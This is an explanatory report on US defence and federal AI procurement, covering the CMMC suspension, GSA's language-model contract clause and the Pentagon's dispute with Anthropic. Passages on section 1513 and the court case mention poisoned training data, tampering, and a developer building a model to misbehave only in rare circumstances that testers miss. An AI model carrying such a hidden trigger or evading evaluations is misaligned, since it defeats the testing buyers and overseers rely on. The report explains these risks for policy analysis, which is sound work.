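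Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, ordered the suspension. Michael Duffey, its head of acquisition, sent a companion memo telling officials to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from new solicitations. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), officials must also remove them from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. These requirements had therefore reached some contracts before Phase 2 extended them to contracts generally.

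Under the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), contractors must still meet SP 800-171, but the department will rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" to enforce it. Most contractors will therefore return to attesting to their own compliance, the arrangement whose failure led to CMMC.

One reason, Davies said, was that there were too few assessors to do the work by November (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). In May, experts had said that the programme had around 100 assessors and needed thousands (Host, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, 2026). To assess all 78,085 suppliers once every three years, 100 assessors would each have to complete about 260 assessments a year, or five a week. *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*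 (Jenner & Block) puts the number of contractors that would eventually need assessment higher, at more than 100,000.

When appointments are in short supply, a contractor with excellent security would lose the contract if it could not get one in time, and the buyer would learn nothing about its security from the missing certificate. The shortage alone would have justified a delay, but the department gave the broader reason that the programme cost small firms too much.

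### What certification costs, and whether small firms left

In the draft rule that Schoemaker cites, self-assessment is estimated to cost about $14,300 a year, and outside assessment and certification $37,000. By the formula in the first section, a contractor with a 20% chance of winning would need more than $185,000 of yearly margin at stake to justify spending $37,000. The estimate for the whole programme was $4 billion a year, apparently for suppliers, while the department would spend $10 million. Because the department directly pays so little of the cost, it may well require too much proof, though suppliers presumably recover some of their costs through their prices.

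The Small Business Administration, the federal agency for small firms, made a far higher estimate: certification could cost about $593,800 per small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Spread over the three years that a certificate lasts, that is nearly $200,000 a year, and the same contractor would need almost $1 million of yearly margin. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses combined.

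These figures probably cover different costs. The draft rule's estimate left out the cost of implementing security controls that contracts already required. If the Small Business Administration included that cost, it would explain much of the gap.

*CMMC Pause*, Hive Systems' post on the suspension, summarizes a Federal News Network investigation into the replies to the defence department's request for comments. Hive Systems is a security company that sells CMMC services. Internal summaries covered 997 replies, 509 of them from defence firms. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect, and some also complained about assessors' fees.

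Suspending the assessment would save a contractor that had honestly met SP 800-171 the assessor's fee and some preparation. It would save much more for a contractor that had declared compliance without doing the work, because that contractor could continue without paying for the controls that the assessment would have forced it to implement.

The department states that reports from the Small Business Administration and other data "confirmed" that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work, but it gives no number in either announcement. Any companies that had left by July 2026 did so before outside assessment became general, so they may have left because they expected the cost, because a main contractor was already asking for a certificate, or because of the controls themselves. Small firms may well have found the programme a burden, but it is much less clear how many it drove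 away and how many of those the suspension will bring back.

Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses, and that over half favoured pausing the programme and seeking some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is weak evidence about contractors in general, because the firms with most reason to reply were those that disliked the programme or made money from it. It also doesn't amount to a call for abolition. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard.

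Davies also raised two objections unrelated to cost. She said that an assessment shows how secure a company was on the day, while attackers keep changing their methods, and that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a factory's production line running during an attack. Both points are fair, but a self-assessment has the same faults and no outside check.

The department gave its reform task force 60 days and asked it to consider alternatives to outside assessors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. By late October the task force had listed options including clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security frameworks and a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department had not approved any of them.

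The suspension upset businesses that had grown up around the requirement. A Florida assessment firm sued the department in December, arguing that it had bypassed the public rulemaking process (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). Contractors that had already paid for certification also lost an advantage, because rivals without a certificate can now compete with them. Main contractors can still ask their subcontractors for a certificate. If enough do, outside assessment could survive as a de facto standard without the government's help.

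### What happens to a contractor that lies

With outside assessments suspended, the main threat to a dishonest contractor is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly uses a false statement to get government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so deliberately avoiding checks does not protect a company. FutureFeed's *DOW CMMC RFI Response Builder* notes that the act still covers statements about cybersecurity during the pause.

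In January 2021, MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a security score of 104 out of 110 to the Department of Defense. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its real score was −142. The company did not correct the reported score until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. It had also used an outside email host without making sure the host met the government's security requirements for cloud services.

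The Justice Department announced in March 2025 that MORSECORP had agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case brought by a whistleblower. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, and the whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. The government had paid for work under contracts that required a certain level of security, and MORSECORP had not provided it, so the government did not have to show that anyone had stolen its data.

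The two scores were 246 points apart on a 313-point scale. A difference that large suggests that nobody had checked very carefully, rather than that an honest company had misread a few requirements. An outside assessor would very likely have found the problem before the department awarded a contract. Instead, it emerged through a False Claims Act case after years of exposure, and only because somebody came forward.

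Whether the threat deters other companies depends on how likely they are to be caught. If a firm can save $500,000 by skipping the controls and would pay $4.6 million if caught, lying is cheaper as long as the chance of discovery is below about 11%. Large settlements make lying more expensive, but they do little to raise the chance of discovery beyond giving employees more reason to report their employer.

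### Congress asks for AI security in defence contracts

Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the defence department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering companies that develop, host or store AI for it. The framework must protect source code and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could use them to run the model. The framework must also address tampering, poisoned training data and disloyal employees.

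Congress told the department to extend existing frameworks such as CMMC and to put the new requirements into contracts by changing its procurement rules. It wanted a progress report by June 2026. In July, the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments. Its release that month does not mention section 1513. Until the department decides how much outside checking CMMC will include, an AI security rule built on it could either require assessors to verify compliance or let contractors attest to their own.

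Section 1513 does not require a developer to show that its model gives correct answers or refuses dangerous requests. The department could comply fully and still buy a model that invents facts, as long as the developer kept the weights safe. Section 1533 of the same act sets up a team to work out how the department should assess AI models themselves.

### FedRAMP and AI sold as a cloud service

Civilian agencies have had a similar system for cloud services since 2011. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for cloud services that hold government data, and an independent assessor normally checks them before an agency authorizes the service. The requirements come from another NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, and increase with the damage a breach would do. There are currently 156 required controls at the low level, 323 at the moderate and 410 at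 the high. Defence contractors that keep sensitive information in the cloud must use a provider that meets the moderate level or its equivalent. MORSECORP broke this rule by using an email provider that did not.

FedRAMP has no separate test for AI. A chatbot that an agency uses over the internet is a cloud service, so its provider must show that it controls access, encrypts data, keeps logs and responds to incidents. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FedRAMP and has also drafted a contract clause for language models. In August 2025 it said it would prioritize AI services for routine use by government workers. These services would go through FedRAMP 20x, a faster process that relies more on automated evidence.

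A developer can also reach agencies through a cloud company that already has authorization. Microsoft, for example, offers OpenAI's models inside its authorized government cloud. This route spares a small developer much of the expense that drives small firms out of defence work. But the assessor examines the cloud company's security, and the developer may not have to change anything about its model.

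### Could AI risk rules follow the same path?

Schoemaker argued in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (May 2024) that contracts could make AI risk management binding, as they had done in cybersecurity. He wrote the paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, when AI risk management in the United States was almost entirely voluntary. No company had to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the promises that leading developers had made to the White House were unenforceable.

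The government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, and he argues that companies that want the money accept its conditions, then often carry the new practices over to their commercial business. He says this is how NIST's cybersecurity framework became the "de facto standard" around the world.

The mechanism is plausible, and it matches how one NIST face recognition result can serve many customers. The example is less convincing, because NIST's cybersecurity framework was free and useful even to companies that had never held a government contract. Its worldwide spread therefore does not show how many companies adopted it because of procurement. The record of SP 800-171 is evidence against the mechanism, since even companies that had signed contracts requiring the standard often failed to implement it.

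The government's influence over AI developers may also be weaker. By Schoemaker's figures, AI accounted for $3.3 billion of contract awards in 2022, about 0.4% of the total. Spending on AI has grown since then, but a company that depends on defence work has far more reason to accept an expensive condition than a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere. Virginia's police had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

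Schoemaker expected difficulties, since the department had already retreated from the first version of CMMC, and several of his recommendations address the causes of that retreat. He wanted requirements to vary with risk, and complained that the White House's 2024 guidance put a factory robot that sorts parts under the same rules as a missile that uses AI to find its target. He would require audits only where the risk justified the expense. Private auditors would do much of the work, but the government would make the final decision.

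The 2026 suspension of CMMC supports Schoemaker's advice on cost but weakens his hope that contracts can give a standard lasting force. CMMC already reserved outside assessment for sensitive information, and it still ran out of assessors and political support. President Trump revoked the executive order that Schoemaker hoped to build on in January 2025. A new administration can fairly easily withdraw a requirement that the executive branch imposes on its own suppliers. Even CMMC, which was set out in regulations, was suspended by memo, though a court has yet to rule on the assessment firm's lawsuit.

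The comparison has a deeper problem when applied to a model's behaviour instead of a company's security. An assessor can check whether a contractor asks for a second proof of identity by watching an employee log in. GovDataHosting's *The Self-Assessment Grace Period Is Ending* counts 320 assessment objectives behind the 110 requirements, and most of them call for this sort of check. The work is tedious, but two competent assessors should usually agree.

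There is no comparable list for how a language model should behave. A contract could require a model to refuse dangerous requests, but somebody would have to decide which requests count, how to word them and how often to repeat them. Repetition matters because the same model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If it complies once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. An agency whose model received a million such requests a year would have about 1,000 failures.

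Model tests also go out of date faster than procurement rules. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. By 2023 GPT-4 was scoring 86%, and the exam was becoming less useful for distinguishing the best models. CMMC took about six years from its launch to reach general use in contracts, and the department still enforces the 2020 revision of SP 800-171, which NIST replaced in 2024. Rules about passwords and encryption are still useful after six years, but every serious competitor would probably pass a model test that old.

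Schoemaker's proposal could work now for protecting model weights from theft, because assessors can examine a developer's locks, logins and networks much as they examine any other contractor's. For model behaviour, a contract would do better to name a testing body than a particular test. The FBI's notice works roughly this way, since NIST can change its test photographs without anyone having to rewrite the contract.

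## The US government's contract clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through. Since 19 October 2026 it has had to include clause 552.239-7001 in new contracts for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause requires no test before award, so a developer can win a contract with a model that nobody outside the company has tested. During the contract, the government may test the model in any way it chooses and stop using it at any time.

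### The policy behind the clause

The clause puts two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) into contract language. The first, M-25-22 of April 2025, tells agencies buying AI to favour American products, keep control of government data and avoid depending on one supplier. It also encourages them to try products out before choosing, but lets them decide which tests to use.

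The second, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out an executive order that President Trump signed that July. The order requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles", according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), an article on the news site FedScoop. The two principles are truthfulness and ideological neutrality. M-26-04 requires agencies to write these into their contracts for language models and to collect documents about the model from the seller. It doesn't specify how truthful a model must be or how to measure neutrality.

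The order and the memoranda bind the agencies, so sellers face something close to a legal requirement. A seller can refuse the terms, but then the agency cannot buy. GSA had to turn two principles that came with no way to measure them into contract terms a company could sign.

### Three versions in seven months

GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. After companies objected, GSA postponed the clause to a later update of the catalogue and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

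That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI of every kind and dealt mainly with data. The government would own whatever its staff typed in and whatever the system produced, and the contractor could not train its models on either. The draft banned foreign AI. It also barred systems from refusing requests because of the contractor's "discretionary policies", the sort of restriction at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A few lines near the end covered the government's right to test.

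GSA published a second draft of the clause, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. This version covered only language models that process government data, but it was stricter in other ways. The first draft had asked for "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles. The second required contractors to ensure that the model followed them, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also lists concessions to contractors: a cap on what a contractor would owe if the government had to remove its system, and a written warning with a chance to fix the problem before termination.

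GSA released the final text at the end of September. The main changes were these:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI | LLMs that process government data | LLM products the government buys and puts its data into |
| Truthful, neutral answers | "Commercial efforts" | A duty to ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" at factual answers |
| Other firms in the supply chain | Main contractor answers for all of them | Duties pass to each according to its role | Duties pass only to those that handle government data |
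| Government may suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA issued the clause as a *class deviation*, an instruction to its buying staff to use wording that differs from the published regulation. Staff must follow it until GSA rescinds it or makes it a regulation (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. Until then, GSA can withdraw the clause as easily as it issued it, much as the defence department suspended CMMC's outside assessments by memo.

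### Who has to comply

The final clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an agentic system (software that carries out tasks by itself) or a document tool that contains a language model. The model must be a material feature of the product, and government data must go into it or come out of it. The clause does not apply if only the contractor uses the model, for its own internal work, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. For example, it covers a chatbot that a consultancy sells to an agency for answering taxpayers' questions, but not one that the consultancy uses to draft its own invoices. It also does not cover the FBI's face-matching software.

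*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes how the June draft passed duties down to developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain, including companies that had no contract with the government. Under the final clause, the duties reach a firm only if it designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the model and also handles government data.

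A company may sell an agency an assistant built on another developer's model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the clause applies to the developer because those servers process the agency's questions. If the company downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, the developer doesn't receive the questions and has no obligations to the government under the clause.

The main contractor's evidence of compliance consists of the flow-down terms, its records of how it vetted subcontractors, and the subcontractors' attestations. None of these documents shows how often the model is wrong.

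Under its regulation, GSA "must not require a certification from an offeror or contractor" unless a federal statute allows it. "Certification" here seems to mean a seller's own formal statement, closer to an attestation than to an outside auditor's certificate. The March draft would have required contractors to "certify" that they had deleted government data at the end of a contract. The final clause calls for written documentation of the deletion instead, possibly because of this restriction.

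### "Reasonable efforts" at factual answers

The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts. The model must also "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", according to the text quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

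The contractor promises only to try, so it has not necessarily broken the contract if its model invents a court case. It may have trained the model sensibly and still got a bad answer. In Dranove and Jin's terms, the duty concerns inputs more than outputs. A careful company would probably not agree to more, since no developer can guarantee that its model will never state a falsehood. But the duty is hard to enforce, because to prove a breach, an agency would have to show what went wrong inside the developer's training process.

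GSA removed most of the unbiased AI principles from the clause, but the contractor must still hand over documents and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks. In the March draft, GSA asked only for existing commercial documents, such as system cards (developers' published reports on a model's abilities and risks), together with known biases and performance figures. That request amounts only to disclosure, because the developer chose the tests and wrote the report.

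### No test before award

The March draft did not require sellers to take a test to win a contract. Contractors had until 30 days after the award to disclose which AI systems they would use, unless the contracting officer asked sooner, so an agency could in principle have signed a contract without knowing which model it was buying.

The government has the right to test the system "as deployed and configured" for its users. That system exists only once the agency has bought it and set it up. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for companies that buy AI, says the final clause keeps this right in paragraph (j). The government may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government".

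Testing is therefore a loose condition of performance. The contractor must let the government test and help it do so. The March draft said the contractor "must provide" tools for automated testing, but GSA softened this to best efforts in the final clause. The clause sets no pass mark, and the last item on the list allows the government to choose new measures after the contract is signed.

The GSA clause does not require a test before award, but an agency can still require one in its own tender, as Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency did when it made bidders take part in a trial.

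### What a test after award can do

Testing under GSA's clause covers the product in use, including the instructions the contractor has given the model, the documents it can search and the filters around it. This is a large advantage over the NIST face recognition tests, which score only an algorithm, because any of these parts can change the answers a user gets.

The March draft also let the government keep its test questions secret and choose whether to share the results. Secrecy protects the questions, as in NIST's AITE programme. But a contractor that learns only that its model did badly will struggle to fix it or to argue that the test was unfair. Unlike a face recognition developer with a NIST score, a chatbot developer whose good result is kept secret can't use it to win other customers, and the next agency may run a different test anyway.

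Whether the right to test changes what developers do depends on how often agencies use it. Let *K* be the cost of improving the model, Δ*s* the resulting fall in the chance that the government suspends it, and *R* the margin left on the contract. The work pays for itself when

*K* < Δ*s* × *R*

The clause gives agencies the right to test models but not the staff to do it. An agency with nobody who knows how to write a benchmark hardly ever tests, which gives developers less reason to improve their models. For example, a developer might have $3 million of margin left on a contract and be considering improvements that cost $100,000 (both figures are invented). If agencies test often, the improvements might cut the chance of suspension from 10% to 4%, which is worth $180,000, so the developer makes them. If agencies hardly ever test, the chance might fall from 1% to 0.4%, which is worth only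 $18,000, so the developer leaves the model as it is.

The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the earlier drafts tied suspension to performance problems. A good test result therefore doesn't protect a contractor from suspension. An agency could suspend a model for failing a test, because an official disliked its answers, or for no stated reason. A developer that thinks suspension has little to do with quality has less reason to spend money on quality.

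Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but told FedScoop that she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with the developer. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter final text reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The risk arises because the buyer can choose the measure later. Officials would find a published test with a fixed passing score much harder to manipulate, although developers could more easily tune their models to it.

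### Notice when a model gets worse

Developers adjust language models and the filters around them while customers are using them, so a model can change while keeping the same name. The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes the model's answers less truthful, more biased or otherwise worse, or that weakens its safety guardrails. The notice must describe the change, the reason for it, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm the contractor found.

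For a buyer without its own tests, this may be the most useful part of the clause. But Zava points out that it gives no advance warning. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, and by then the agency may have been using the worse model for weeks.

Having to report problems also gives contractors a reason not to look for them, as it did for Dranove and Jin's drug company. A developer that tests its updates carelessly will find fewer problems to report. The March draft partly addressed this by requiring contractors to make commercial efforts to check their systems' output regularly against verified factual sources. The government's own tests also help, because a contractor that expects the agency to find a problem has less reason to avoid finding it first.

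The clause covers only "material" changes, and the contractor is the first to judge which changes are material. Suppose an update makes a model refuse 1% fewer dangerous requests and answer 5% more of the harmless ones it used to refuse. The developer may consider this an improvement, while a cautious agency would think the safeguards had been weakened.

### Trying out the next model

Developers often retire models, and an agency that has built a service on one then has to move to its successor. Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, the clause requires it to use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the old and new models side by side. The access should last at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, and it includes the new model's documentation.

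These periods have been in the text since March, though the law firm PilieroMazza described them in June as a relaxation of the earlier terms. The phrase "reasonable efforts" has also been there since March, and it does not guarantee the agency access. Under the March draft, the parties to an individual order could also agree to change this paragraph and the seven-day notice, but they did not have the same option for the paragraph on the government's right to test.

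Side-by-side access lets the agency put the same questions to both models, but how much it learns depends on how many questions it has. Suppose the old model gets 2% of answers wrong and the new one 4%. On 200 questions, the agency should expect about four errors from the old model and eight from the new, a gap that could easily be luck. On 2,000 questions, it should expect about 40 and 80, which is very unlikely to be luck. Zava writes that without your own tests, "an evaluation window is just a countdown". An agency that starts collecting questions on the day the notice arrives could spend most of its 15 days collecting them.

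A contractor that resells another company's model can promise even less, because it doesn't decide when the model retires. It must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. A reseller that used its full five business days would have left its customers about 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day trial if the agency has its questions ready and access takes less than a month to arrange.

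OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, on the same day in November. An agency that had built its tests on that tool would have had to move those tests as well.

### What companies objected to, and what GSA changed

More than 75 organizations and people commented on the June draft. Few of the published objections were about testing. Most were about responsibility for someone else's model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir shared this concern.

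Palantir and Nvidia objected to the draft clause for different reasons. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's AI does, because such systems don't always give the same answer twice. Nvidia objected on behalf of developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The draft would have put duties on publishers who never see government data and have no dealings with the government. Nvidia argued that those publishers could not comply, so the rule would shut their models out of federal contracts. It cited a July letter defending such models, signed by more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

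Nvidia largely got what it wanted. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final flow-down roughly follows that principle. GSA also excused *fully open* models from the flow-down of terms on foreign ownership and control. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's design, weights and code, and the data used to train and test it. Developers of *open-weight* models, who publish the weights but not the code and data behind them, don't qualify. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, had asked GSA to fix the flow-down for open-weight developers (PSC, 2026), so it got only part of what it wanted.

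Palantir got less of what it wanted, since it had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to make one for the whole government, and GSA went ahead. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must now use "best efforts" in vetting its subcontractors. According to Will, this is stricter than the "due diligence" of the June draft, but Wiley's alert describes the duty as best efforts *to conduct* due diligence, which sounds milder. Companies and their lawyers will probably dispute the meaning when a problem first arises.

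The second big complaint was about neutrality. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors can answer only for what they control, and that those running somebody else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality. The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents large software companies, wanted the clause to require only commercially reasonable efforts. GSA replaced the unconditional duty with "reasonable efforts" and deleted the ban on building "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it showed how unworkable the requirement was. The executive order still stands, however, and GSA cannot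 repeal it.

The Coalition also objected to having to show a model's intermediate steps, such as the searches it ran before answering. The final clause calls for a summary of only those steps that the system performs and records. It also describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", a sensible warning because officials might otherwise treat it as one.

GSA conceded little on timing. PSC had asked GSA to phase the clause in, but the clause became mandatory for new contracts three weeks after GSA released the text. Contracting officers may decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

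The government's right to run its own tests barely changed through both rounds of comment. Perhaps companies did not object to it. They may also have worried about it less than about other terms, because the test had no pass mark and the agency running it had few testers. They fought hardest over the duties that would have cost them money on the first day of the contract.

Several companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts if the terms were too harsh. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, still thinks that parts of the final text could deter technology companies. The clause is economically binding for a company that sells mainly through GSA. A developer with hundreds of millions of private customers could refuse the clause, although the final terms give it much less reason to do so than the June draft did.

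### USAi and NIST's evaluation centre

USAi, a platform GSA opened in August 2025, lets government staff try and compare language models from several developers free of charge. GSA also encourages the use of such tools in its own work. In the memo, Koses advises buying staff with questions about the new rules to "try asking GSAi first", meaning GSA's own chatbot, before they email a colleague.

In March 2026, the month of the first draft, GSA also signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced AI and tests some models before release. They plan to work on better ways to evaluate the AI that agencies buy. This work could supply the tests the clause lacks, since most agencies will never have the staff to design a good test of truthfulness or safety.

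CAISI has published evaluations of particular models. In September 2025, before the agreement with GSA, it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. That report was a warning about Chinese models in general and was not tied to a contract. GSA does not appear to publish a table of USAi results comparable to NIST's face recognition scores.

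Neither USAi nor CAISI decides what the government buys. The March draft of the clause mentions neither, and the accounts of the final text describe no role for them in choosing a winner. Officials who have tried four models on USAi may well favour the one they liked best, but a developer whose model isn't on USAi can still bid.

That could change without any amendment to the clause. The FBI could demand NIST results because NIST was already publishing them. If CAISI published results for language models, any agency could make a score a condition of award by adding one line to a tender.

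## The US government and the developers of the most advanced models

The developers of the most advanced models earn most of their money from businesses and consumers, so they can afford to turn down a government customer whose terms they dislike. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. But in June, Anthropic took its two most powerful models off the market at the government's insistence. This time the government used export controls, which apply to a company whether or not the government is its customer.

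### The contract and the demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and it authorized Claude under FedRAMP at the high level. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

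The terms of use barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The contract was the only barrier to these uses, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans and could not see what the department typed.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, anyone affiliated with the department, and every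 other agency. He also suggested that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

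A *supply chain risk* designation lets the department exclude a supplier from its national security systems. Congress created the power in 2010 because it feared that adversaries could attack military networks through the technology the department bought. In 2012 the department said the threat came from foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". Hegseth used the power against an American company that had refused a contract term.

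### Each side's reasons

Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It judged from its own training and testing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would do little to protect Americans. A better model might remove the objection about weapons, but no test result could remove the one about surveillance. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

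Hegseth replied that the department had many other suppliers, and that they had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, set out the security case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might contain hidden biases, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to the two bans.

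If Michael's account of the phone calls is right, the department had a real problem, since no commander wants to call a supplier for permission during an operation. Thayer (2026) makes the argument more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He objects to the uncertainty when a vital AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

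The claim about sabotage is weaker. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

The department's own tests might have mattered here. Judge Lin noted that the government's record does not explain why testing each model before use would fail to reveal hidden biases. Tests could miss problems if a dishonest developer built a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances that testers never think to try. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining question was whether the department trusted Anthropic, and more tests can do little to resolve distrust of a developer.

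### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had made two designations under separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company brought two cases on 9 March.

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the 2010 law. In her view, the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. A few days before he called the company a danger, Hegseth had threatened to compel it to supply Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

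In April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under a 2018 procurement security law, declined to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

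Those two judges formed the majority that upheld the designation on 25 September. They found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). They also found no breach of the Constitution, so the two courts disagree about more than the wording of two statutes.

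The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Lin's ruling was against the wider bans, which covered other federal agencies and contractors' unrelated business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

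### What the refusal cost

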